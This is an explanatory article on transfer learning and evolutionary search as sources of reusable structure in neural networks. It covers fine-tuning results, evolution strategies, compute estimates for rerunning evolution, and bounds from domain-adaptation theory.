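# Transfer learning and evolutionary search as sources of reusable structure

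## What transfer learning and evolutionary search are

In machine learning, transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to do another task better or with less data. Evolutionary search finds solutions by variation and selection. A program makes many candidates, scores them, and builds the next round from the best. The two methods developed separately, but both can produce reusable structure, meaning features, network designs or learning rules that, once found, help on many tasks. Some researchers argue that training a large model on broad data can stand in, with less computation, for the natural evolution that gave animals brains that are ready to learn.

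Most research on both methods concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers are the network's representation of the input. A feature is one of these numbers, or a pattern among them, that tracks something in the input, such as an edge or fur. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. Training from scratch means starting with random weights and using data from one task alone.

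### Transfer, step by step

In transfer learning, a network learns a source task, and engineers then reuse its weights for a target task. Pratt already used the terms "source" and "target" in the 1992 paper *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, for networks that learned a target problem faster because they started with weights from a related one. Today the source task is usually much broader than any target task, and training on it is called pre-training.

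Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, used transfer learning to sort short texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Their source task was predicting the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. This task needs no human labelling, because the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. They kept the weights and continued the next-word training on text from the target task, because film reviews are written differently from encyclopaedia articles. Finally, they added new layers on top that output a probability for each class, and trained on labelled examples. Only these new layers started from random weights. Pre-training took the most computation, but it had to be done only once.

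There are three common ways to use a pre-trained model on a target task, and they differ in how much of the model changes.

In a linear probe, the engineer freezes the pretrained model's weights $\theta$, runs each input $x$ through the model to get a list of features $z = f_{\theta}(x)$, and trains only a simple classifier on top, $y = \mathbf{W}z$. With 1,000 features and two classes, $\mathbf{W}$ holds just 2,000 numbers, so a few labelled examples can be enough to train it. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) explains that researchers also use the probe to test the features, because if such a weak classifier succeeds, the features must already separate the classes.

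Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the target data and lets the old weights move. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training wipes out what the model had learned before. Howard and Ruder guarded against it by giving each layer a learning rate (the size of its steps) 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above, and by releasing the layers for training one at a time from the top down. Their reasoning was that lower layers hold general features, while higher ones hold features specific to the source task. They compared several procedures on film reviews (IMDb), questions (TREC-6) and news topics (AG). These are the error rates in per cent:

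| How they trained the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Pre-trained, last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Pre-trained, all layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Pre-trained, with their safeguards | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Training only the last layer, which is similar to linear probing, did worse than training from scratch on two of the three tasks. The same pre-trained weights can therefore help or hurt performance, depending on how they are reused.

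Fine-tuning also does not always give the best accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), fine-tuned models averaged 85.1% accuracy on test data of the same kind as their training data, against 82.9% for linear probes. But the probes did better on test data of a clearly different kind.

The third way is to put examples in the prompt, the text that a language model receives and continues. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. For translation, a prompt might contain dozens of English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a final English sentence, which the model continues in French. Learning from the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored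 64.3% with an instruction only, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. Fine-tuning typically took thousands of labelled examples or more for each task, though in 2020 it still gave better results on most tasks.

### How to measure the gain

Researchers measure what the earlier training contributed by plotting performance on the target task against the number of target examples, for one model with the earlier training and one without it. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, points out that the benefit can appear as better results from a fixed training set or as fewer examples needed for a fixed result. These are the vertical and horizontal distances between the two curves.

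With 100 labelled examples, Howard and Ruder's model matched one trained from scratch on 10 times as many examples for film reviews and 20 times as many for news items. The "100×" in their abstract is a film-review result that also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Pretraining helps less as target data accumulate. Removing the Wikipedia pretraining stage from their full procedure raised the error from 5.69% to 10.67% on the 5,500 questions of TREC-6, but only from 5.38% to 5.52% on the 120,000 news items.

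Such a plot leaves out the resources used for the source task. The horizontal axis counts film reviews but not the 103 million words of Wikipedia used for pre-training. That is fair if many target tasks reuse the pre-trained model, but it becomes a problem when one wants to know whether pre-training takes fewer resources than some other way of getting the same structure.

Another measure of transfer is how much it speeds up learning. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) describes an experiment from 1980–81 in which a small network learned to recognise the 26 letters as printed by one terminal. This took 395 trials from scratch, but 178 when the network had already learned the letters of a different terminal. Reuse can also make the target result worse than training from scratch, which is called negative transfer. In an earlier experiment,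 a fresh network learned to tell A from B after seeing each letter once, but a network that had first learned E and F needed to see each of them four times.

### Evolutionary search, step by step

Evolutionary search needs no gradient, only a score. The generic loop runs as follows.

1. Create a population, for example fifty networks with random weights.
2. Run every candidate on the task and give it a single number, its fitness.
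3. Select the candidates with the highest fitness as parents.
4. Produce offspring by varying the parents. Mutation changes some values at random, and crossover assembles a new candidate from pieces of two parents.
5. Replace most of the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2, until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

Evolutionary search methods vary a good deal in their details. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, in which each candidate is a string of bits that encodes a network. Fitter strings are more likely to become parents, and the best few survive unchanged into the next generation. Evolutionary search applied to the weights or wiring of neural networks is called neuroevolution.

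Because the loop uses only the score, it can also work on problems that gradient descent cannot handle directly, such as choosing which units to connect or learning a task where the score arrives only at the end of a long game. However, the score only ranks the candidates and does not show which weights lowered it, so the search has to try a great many candidates.

### One step of an evolution strategy by hand

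An evolution strategy (ES), in the form now common for neural networks, keeps a single list of weights instead of a crowd of survivors. It makes noisy copies of the list, scores them, and moves the list towards the copies that did better. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use an update that amounts to

$$g = \frac{F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\epsilon_n}{n\sigma}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha g$$

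Here $\theta$ is the current list of weights, $g$ is the estimated gradient, $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise for copy $i$, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, $F_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $n$ is the number of copies, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Take a "network" with one weight $x$ and the score $F(x) = -(x-3)^2$, which is highest at $x = 3$. Start at $x = 0$, with $\sigma = 1$ and two copies whose noise is $+1$ and $-1$. The copy at $1$ scores $-(1-3)^2 = -4$. The copy at $-1$ scores $-(-1-3)^2 = -16$. Multiply each score by its own noise, add, and divide by $n\sigma = 2$:

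$$\frac{1}{2}\big[(-4)(+1) + (-16)(-1)\big] = \frac{12}{2} = 6$$

Calculus gives the same answer, since the slope of $F$ is $-2(x-3)$, which equals $6$ at $x = 0$. With a step size of $0.1$, the weight moves to $0.6$ and the score improves from $-9$ to $-5.76$. At the second step, the estimate is $4.8$, which again equals the true slope, and the weight moves to $1.08$.

The match is exact because $F$ is a parabola, so the effects of its curvature cancel when the noise is equal and opposite. Salimans and colleagues also test noise in opposite pairs, but they draw it from a bell curve, so a single pair gives the right slope only on average. The slope is harder to estimate for a real network. With a million weights, one pair of copies measures the slope along a single random direction in a million-dimensional space, and a usable estimate may need many pairs. The work splits easily across many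 machines because each machine has to send the others only its score. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk.

### Outer loops, inner loops and inductive bias

Learning can also run inside evolution. In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, a network's fitness is its ability to learn a set of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false answer. Each network learns to produce the answers in an inner loop. A slower outer loop then improves the learner by selecting, over generations, the networks that learned well.

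Pre-training followed by in-context learning has the same two-loop structure. Gradient descent on a huge body of text is the outer loop, and the trained model's use of examples in a prompt is what Brown and colleagues also call the inner loop. They leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the inner loop can have a different learning rate or updating procedure, and inductive biases that the outer loop lacks.

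Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it sees the target data. Suppose the data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6. Most people would pair 4 with 8, but the rule $y = 2x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ also fits the three pairs, and it pairs 4 with 14. The data fit both rules equally well, so the preference for the straight line has to come from the learner. Caruana's paper notes that learning without any bias is impossible, and treats transfer as a way of supplying a better one. Pre-training supplies this bias mainly through the weights from which target learning starts. Evolutionary search can supply it through weights, wiring, or the learning rule.

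### A short history

Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on transfer learning in neural networks in 1976, in Croatian, but for a long time most researchers dated the subject to the early 1990s. In 1997, Caruana described training one network on several related tasks at once. One such network learned to steer from simulated images of a road while also learning to report features such as the position of the road's edges. Its steering errors were about 16% smaller than those of the best network trained only to steer. After deep networks became the main method of image recognition in 2012, classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the standard source task. According to Howard and Ruder, researchers at first fed the features of ImageNet models into simple classifiers, and later fine-tuned several layers or the whole model. In language processing,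 researchers mostly reused only word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for single words, until 2018, when Howard and Ruder and several other groups fine-tuned entire pre-trained language models. Such models grew from about 100 million weights that year to GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies (ES) in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s, while John Holland developed genetic algorithms in the United States. CMA-ES, a 2001 variant of ES, adapts the shape of its noise during the search and became the standard tool for problems with few variables. NEAT (2002), the best-known neuroevolution algorithm, evolves a network's wiring along with its weights, and engineers still build on it, as in the software library *TensorNEAT* (2025). Salimans and colleagues (2017) revived interest in ES for large networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*,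 Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, which is usually done with gradient-based reinforcement learning. Their search starts from a pre-trained model, so it combines transfer learning with evolutionary search.

One question is whether general features and procedures carry over when a network reuses old weights on a new task, or whether the old weights are little more than a good place to start learning. Another is whether pre-training can replace evolution as a source of reusable structure, or whether evolution finds things that training on a large body of data does not.

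## The argument that pre-training can stand in for evolution

Nobody has run evolution and pre-training side by side at full scale, so the argument that pre-training can replace evolution rests on an analogy and rough calculations. Its premises are as follows.

1. A learner that picks up new tasks quickly needs useful structure in place before it meets them.
2. Animals get this structure from evolution, which shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years.
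3. Simulating that process on computers would cost far more than anyone can pay.
4. Pre-training a network on text and other records that people have made gives it comparable structure.
5. Pre-training is therefore the cheaper route to a general learner.

Premise 1 is mostly uncontroversial, since a learner with no inductive bias cannot learn. People disagree about what animals get from evolution and whether a network trained on text acquires anything similar. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that the only alternative to pre-training is a full rerun of evolution, but a much smaller evolutionary search might be enough.

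### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving car work, defended a version of this argument in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had raised the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), that an AI should make sense of the world from raw experience, as a young animal seems to. Karpathy replied that animals are born with a great deal built in. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

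He also gave an example from engineering. At OpenAI he worked on a project called Universe, whose agents were supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from nothing and presses keys almost at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Engineers now train such agents on top of a language model, and the agents are far more competent. This improvement is what we would expect from premise 1, but the comparison is loose because computers also became much faster in the meantime.

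Karpathy calls pre-training "crappy evolution". He said he does not know how to run evolution, but he does know how to train a network to imitate internet documents, which gives it a lot of built-in knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to build on. His claim is more modest than premise 4. He says that pre-training does the same job as evolution in an engineer's workflow, providing a starting point, but he does not say that the two produce the same thing. He warns against reasoning from animals to AI, because such different processes made them, and prefers to call language models "ghosts".

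An analogy like this one can help researchers decide what to look for in a pre-trained network, such as a built-in ability to learn, but it cannot show whether the network has that ability.

### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel doubted that evolution and pre-training produce the same kind of thing. Everything evolution passes on has to go through the genome, which is far too small to list the strength of every connection in a brain. So the brain has to grow, and most of what an adult knows has to come from experience. Evolution therefore seems to have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pre-training puts the knowledge itself into the weights.

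Karpathy accepted part of this argument. In his view, pre-training teaches a network facts and also develops small internal circuits that carry out procedures, because predicting text well requires continuing all sorts of patterns. In-context learning is one product of those circuits. Only the circuits resemble what evolution passes on. Karpathy suspects that the facts hinder models, because he thinks models rely on what they remember and do worse on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

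There is some evidence for the circuits. Karpathy recalled research in which a network was given pairs of numbers that lay on a line and had to predict the partner of a new number. The researchers found signs in the trained weights that the network was doing something like gradient descent inside its layers, and they built a network by hand that does this. He added that nobody is sure how in-context learning works in large models.

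If he is right, pre-training is an outer loop that produces a learner, and Patel's objection is much weaker. But premise 4 then needs different evidence. A model could answer many questions by drawing on facts alone, so the relevant evidence is how well it learns things that were not in its training data. This is why deployed models' scores on unfamiliar tasks matter so much to the argument.

### The genome and the weights

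Patel's objection relies on the small size of the human genome, which Patel gave as three gigabytes. That is about right if each base pair is stored as a whole byte. But each base pair is one of four letters, which takes only two bits to record, so the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs fit in about 750 megabytes. This is a quarter of Patel's figure, which makes the objection stronger.

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each would take about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome, even at the low end of that range. The table compares the genome with three language models, at two bytes per weight. Patel used the first model as an example. The last figure, for a model that xAI was then preparing, comes from a commentator, Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

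| Store | Contents | Size | Multiple of genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs | 0.75 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion weights | 140 GB | about 190 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights | 350 GB | about 470 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion weights | 12,000 GB | about 16,000 |

Patel is right that the genome cannot be a list of weights and must be something closer to a recipe. But the table does not show that a recipe is better, or that a model's extra gigabytes hold only facts. Size is a poor guide to ability, since mice and people have genomes of essentially the same length. The 750 megabytes is also only an upper limit on the brain's share, because the same genome encodes the rest of the body.

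Engineers could in principle copy evolution's approach and search for a small set of instructions that generates a large network. Ajeya Cotra considered this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In one of her scenarios, a model does as much computing as a brain but has only as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each value would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with roughly one to a hundred in an ordinary network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon, because they would have to either understand how the genome builds a brain or invent something equally compact.

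This helps explain why pre-training won out in practice. An ordinary large network can store many kinds of structure, and its designers need to know little about how brains work. But they give up the pressure towards general rules that a very small store might exert, an idea other researchers have tested in simulations of a "genomic bottleneck".

### Skills that evolution never shaped

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, approached premise 2 differently in Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel asked whether the human counterpart of pre-training is evolution or the first fifteen or so years of life. Sutskever thought that pre-training is meant to fill both roles but resembles neither very closely. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much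 less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

Cotra estimates that GPT-3's training text, 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equals about 100 human lifetimes of reading. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens that Patel cites for Llama 3 would equal about 5,000 lifetimes.

Evolution may account for part of the difference. Sutskever grants that it has probably contributed a lot to people's ability to see, hear and move, which their ancestors had to do well for hundreds of millions of years. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they already have excellent vision when they start. He remembers that at age five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, though he had seen little besides the inside of his parents' house.

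Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever argues that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the explanation is probably a better general method of learning rather than complicated built-in knowledge.

This still leaves a role for evolution, since the method of learning presumably evolved too, but it suggests that the most valuable thing evolution passed on is the one Patel described, a way of acquiring knowledge. A model could match people on every mathematics exam and still lack this if it needed thousands of lifetimes of text to do so.

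Perhaps people instead learn mathematics quickly because it draws on older abilities that evolution did shape, such as language and a sense of space. In that case the mathematician is doing transfer learning, with evolution as the source task, and premise 2 holds as written. We can't decide between these readings from the interview. The speed at which people learn one recent skill can't settle the question either, because almost any skill a human can learn draws on older abilities.

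### What evolution would cost

Premise 3 is about money, or rather about computation, and here there are numbers. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. Cotra's "evolution anchor" is an estimate of how many such operations all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She starts from the earliest animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago, and rounds the time since then to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment. Most of them were tiny, so she takes a nematode worm as typical, at roughly 10,000 operations per second. Multiplying gives

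$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Large brains hardly change the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations per second add up to 7 × 10²⁴, a little less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there have been billions of people for only a very short time. Cotra notes that she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

The largest training run on public record in 2026 is that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the research institute Epoch AI. The ratio is

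$$\frac{10^{41}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 2 \times 10^{14}$$

Evolution used 200 trillion times as much computation as training Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a single training run would match evolution's total in a little over twenty years. This estimate is optimistic, because part of the growth depends on companies spending more each year.

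Companies do not always disclose their training runs, so the true record may be higher, but not by enough to make the ratio unimportant. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site at the time could complete that many each month, and expected one site to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. That is about a tenfold increase, while the gap is more than fourteen orders of magnitude. Even if a secret run were a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, evolution would still have used two trillion times as much computation.

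By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and age 32. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations, and evolution took 10¹⁷ times as many.

### Is the anchor too low or too high?

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation inside brains. But a worm's neurons respond to the soil around it, so anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate some sort of soil. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, collects attempts to estimate the compute this would take, along with other criticisms of the anchor.

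The low figures come from examples that Nuño Sempere suggested. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft through a billion simulated years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and running an existing simulation of the atmosphere for the same period would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹.

But that covers only one copy of the game for the entire planet. A Minecraft-grade computer for each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, which is 50 million times the anchor. If the simulation used as much compute for the world as for the brains in it, there would be one such computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, and each would have to serve about 50 million worms. Whether that is enough depends on how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to estimate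 this and gave up, partly because the answer would no longer be based on anything that evolution actually did.

Estimates of the whole process are even higher. The blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt find some of the inputs arbitrary and point out that many atoms in a human body have had nothing to do with intelligence.

Ege Erdil started from the energy that the Earth receives from the sun and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. After large discounts for waste, he estimated 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ respectively. Their sunlight-based estimates are close to the worm-based one, which is mildly reassuring. But we can infer little from this about how much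 computation it would take to rerun evolution, because a computer may need many more operations to imitate a process than the process itself used.

The estimate can also only be made on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, so Earth's history may have been unusually short and easy. Erdil suggests correcting for this by a factor of up to a million, but he also gives an argument for making no correction.

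Other considerations lower the figure, and they matter more for the argument about pre-training. Evolution was not under pressure to save computation. The number of worms alive depends on how much food there is, and whether an animal has offspring is a very noisy signal of how well its brain works. Cotra expects engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy tests.

Her best evidence is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, fewer than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If ability grew with computation at the same rate as in evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. The example is imperfect because DeepMind first trained the program on records of human games, so part of its skill came from people.

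Marius Hobbhahn, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's review, would cut the evolution anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3% because he considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient. Cotra put about 80% on routes that need less compute, and the last 10% on the chance that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

The anchor therefore works best as an upper bound. Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's whole method this way in his Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Later events fit this reading. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but finds that its central forecast, human-level AI around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

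Premise 3 needs only an upper bound, because nobody has enough compute to replay the whole of evolution, even if the estimate is too high by a factor of a million. The conclusion that pre-training takes less compute than the alternative needs more support. A sensible engineer's alternative would be a directed search with a good starting design, a small population and a clean score. The 10⁴¹ figure is not an estimate of the compute for that search, but we can get one from the records of real architecture searches, at least for small versions of the problem.

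### Who paid for the text?

Premise 4 is the weakest step. The text that a network trains on comes from people, whose brains evolved and whose languages, sciences and habits of argument took thousands of years to develop. Pre-training may therefore need relatively little computation because evolution and human culture have already done the most demanding part of the work.

Plots of the gain from transfer leave out the training done on the source task. A count of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ training operations makes the same omission at an earlier stage if it leaves out the work of the people who wrote the training data.

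Typing alone, the most trivial part of the human contribution, takes a large amount of computation. A good typist manages slightly more than one word a second. If people had typed Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens once each, at about three quarters of a word per token, it would have taken them some 10¹³ seconds. At 10¹⁵ brain operations per second, that is 10²⁸ operations, about 20 times the computation used to train Grok 4, not counting the thought that went into what to type. One year of brain activity for everyone now alive comes to about 2 × 10³² operations, or 400,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. How much of this to attribute to the text is a matter of judgement, since people would have been using their brains anyway, but any reasonable share is much larger than the computation used in the training run.

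Developing culture took work separate from evolution, a point Patel raised with Karpathy and credited to Quintin Pope. People seem to have had roughly today's brains 60,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago. In between, they had to build up ways of passing knowledge from one generation to the next. Language models get the result without repeating that work, by training on the documents people use to pass on knowledge. Karpathy agreed only in part, because he thought the models of the time absorbed human culture without building one of their own.

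The force of the objection depends on what the argument is used for. It makes no difference to an engineer choosing a method today, because the text already exists, evolution does not have to be repeated to use it, and pre-training takes fewer resources to produce a capable model. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to conclude that gradient descent on data is more efficient than evolution at *discovering* reusable structure, because the two processes had different jobs. Evolution had to start from scattered nerve cells, while pre-training starts from a large body of text.

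The argument can be partly defended because pre-training does involve a real search. Documents record the results of thinking but mostly leave out the machinery that produced them. No web page contains instructions for in-context learning that a network could copy into its weights, so the network has to find its own procedure for generating such text. The text makes this search far easier, because every next word is evidence about the process that wrote it, whereas evolution got little more than one signal per life.

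If pre-training inherits its structure from people, it should supply more structure where people have left good records than where they have left few. Sutskever's example of something that may be missing is emotion. He described a patient whose brain damage had removed all feeling. The patient still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions give people a constant, built-in sense of whether things are going well. In his view, evolution fixed this sense in place long before anyone could write, and few writers would think to explain it because they have never had to manage without it. He thinks a model might still recover something like it from enough text, but he is not sure.

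## Theory: when structure can carry over between tasks

The argument for pre-training assumes that structure learned on one body of data helps with other tasks. For simple learners, mathematicians can prove when this is true, and they can also prove that it is not true in general.

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible problem, no learner outperforms any other. This is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no facts, so that eight inputs are possible, and a problem is a rule that labels each input 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A learner sees the labels of six inputs and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit the labels it has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two inputs. Averaged across those four rules, any prediction is right exactly half the time, however large the network that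 makes it.

Earlier learning doesn't help either. If the source and target rules can be any pair of the 256, knowing the source leaves every candidate for the target equally likely. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimisation, including evolutionary search.

The theorem is not an argument against transfer, because nobody has to learn in a world where all rules are equally likely. But it does mean that any gain must come from something the source and target tasks share. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* that without assumptions connecting the tasks, a representation is not guaranteed to be useful on a new one. The connection can be weak. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a network trained on about 20 million synthetic examples generated by random computations then learned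 real data from Wikipedia and Linux faster than a fresh network did. The two kinds of data may have had nothing in common except that some process with regularities produced them.

### Reusing a model as it stands

The simplest kind of transfer is to train a model on the source task and use it unchanged on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly this can go. Their example is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to sort the mail of one new user. For a model $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes, they proved that

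$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \lambda$$

The left side is the target error, the share of the new user's mail that the filter gets wrong. The first term on the right is the share of the source mail that it gets wrong.

The second term measures how different the two kinds of input are. Take any two models from the class the engineer is choosing among, and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. $\Delta$ is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models. A difference that no model in the class reacts to, such as a new font for a filter that only counts words, adds nothing. Engineers can roughly estimate the distance without any labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the further apart they are. (The full theorem has one more term, for the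 error of estimating $\Delta$ from a limited sample.)

The third term, $\lambda$, is the source error plus the target error of the single model that does best on both tasks together. If people disagree about what counts as spam, no single filter suits everybody, so $\lambda$ is large.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint model, $h^*$. Wherever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12\Delta$ higher on target inputs than on source inputs, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $\tfrac12\Delta$ gives the bound. For example, if the filter misjudges 4% of source mail, $\tfrac12\Delta$ is 10%, and the best joint filter misjudges 1% of source mail and 2% of the new user's, then the filter's error on the new user's mail is at most 4 + 10 + 1 + 2 = 17%.

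This is only an upper bound, and it is often too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. With books or DVDs as the source, the distance was so large that the bound exceeded the error of random guessing. Distance still ranked the sources correctly, with the more distant ones giving higher error on clothing.

They also studied the case where some labelled target data is available, and trained one model on a weighted mixture of source and target examples. The error from having too few target examples shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{c/m}$ for $m$ target examples and a model of capacity $c$ (for a linear classifier, about the number of its weights). The error from the difference between source and target never shrinks. There is a sharp threshold where the first error falls below the second. Beyond it, source data can only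 do harm, however much of it there is.

For a linear classifier that counts 1,600 words and word pairs, the threshold is about 3,130 clothing reviews when DVD reviews are the source. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, also gives the distances for the other sources, and the remaining thresholds can be calculated from these with the same formula.

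| Source reviews | Estimated distance from clothing (0 to 1) | Clothing reviews at which the source stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | 2,600 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 3,100 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 8,000 |
| Kitchen goods | 0.336 | 14,200 |

The counts are unreliable because the formula drops constants and ignores $\lambda$. The pattern is more useful, since it explains how negative transfer can arise and implies that the threshold rises in proportion to the model's capacity. A large network should therefore keep benefiting from source data at much larger target sample sizes than a linear classifier does, which may be why Howard and Ruder still found a small gain from pre-training with 120,000 labelled news items.

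Blitzer and colleagues point out a case the bound does not capture, in which the target labels are exactly the source labels reversed. Every model that does well on one task then fails on the other, so $\lambda$ is as large as it can be, even though the source labels fully determine the target labels. Keeping the source model's features and retraining only its last layer would solve the target task almost immediately.

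### Reusing the features

Du and colleagues analysed this second kind of transfer. In their simplest case, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. All the tasks share $k$ features, far fewer than $d$, each a weighted sum of those $d$ numbers. The tasks differ only in the weights on these features.

The learner gets $T$ source tasks with $n_1$ examples each. It finds the set of features that lets it fit all the source tasks best, freezes them, and uses $n_2$ examples of the target task to fit $k$ new weights on top. This is a linear probe. Without constants and logarithms, its error on the target task, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, grows as

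$$\frac{dk}{n_1T} + \frac{k}{n_2} \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{d}{n_2}\ \text{from scratch.}$$

Each term is a number of unknowns divided by the number of examples used to estimate them. All $n_1T$ source examples help estimate the $dk$ unknowns in the shared features, which leaves only $k$ unknowns to estimate from the target data. A learner that starts from scratch has to estimate $d$ unknowns from the target data alone.

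Take inputs of $d$ = 1,000 numbers, $k$ = 10 features, $T$ = 100 source tasks with $n_1$ = 10,000 examples each, and $n_2$ = 200 target examples. Then

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10}{10{,}000 \times 100} + \frac{10}{200} = 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{1{,}000}{200} = 5$$

These errors are in units of the noise variance. The error of 5 is best read as failure, since 200 examples cannot determine 1,000 unknowns. Learning from scratch would take about 16,700 target examples to reach an error of 0.06. More source data would barely reduce the 0.06 error achieved with transfer, because 0.05 of it comes from estimating the target task's own ten weights.

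The advantage shrinks as the number of target examples grows. With 10,000 target examples the two figures are 0.011 and 0.1, so the ratio falls from about 80 to 9. The proof does not cover target samples much larger than this, because it requires each source task to have at least about as many examples as the target.

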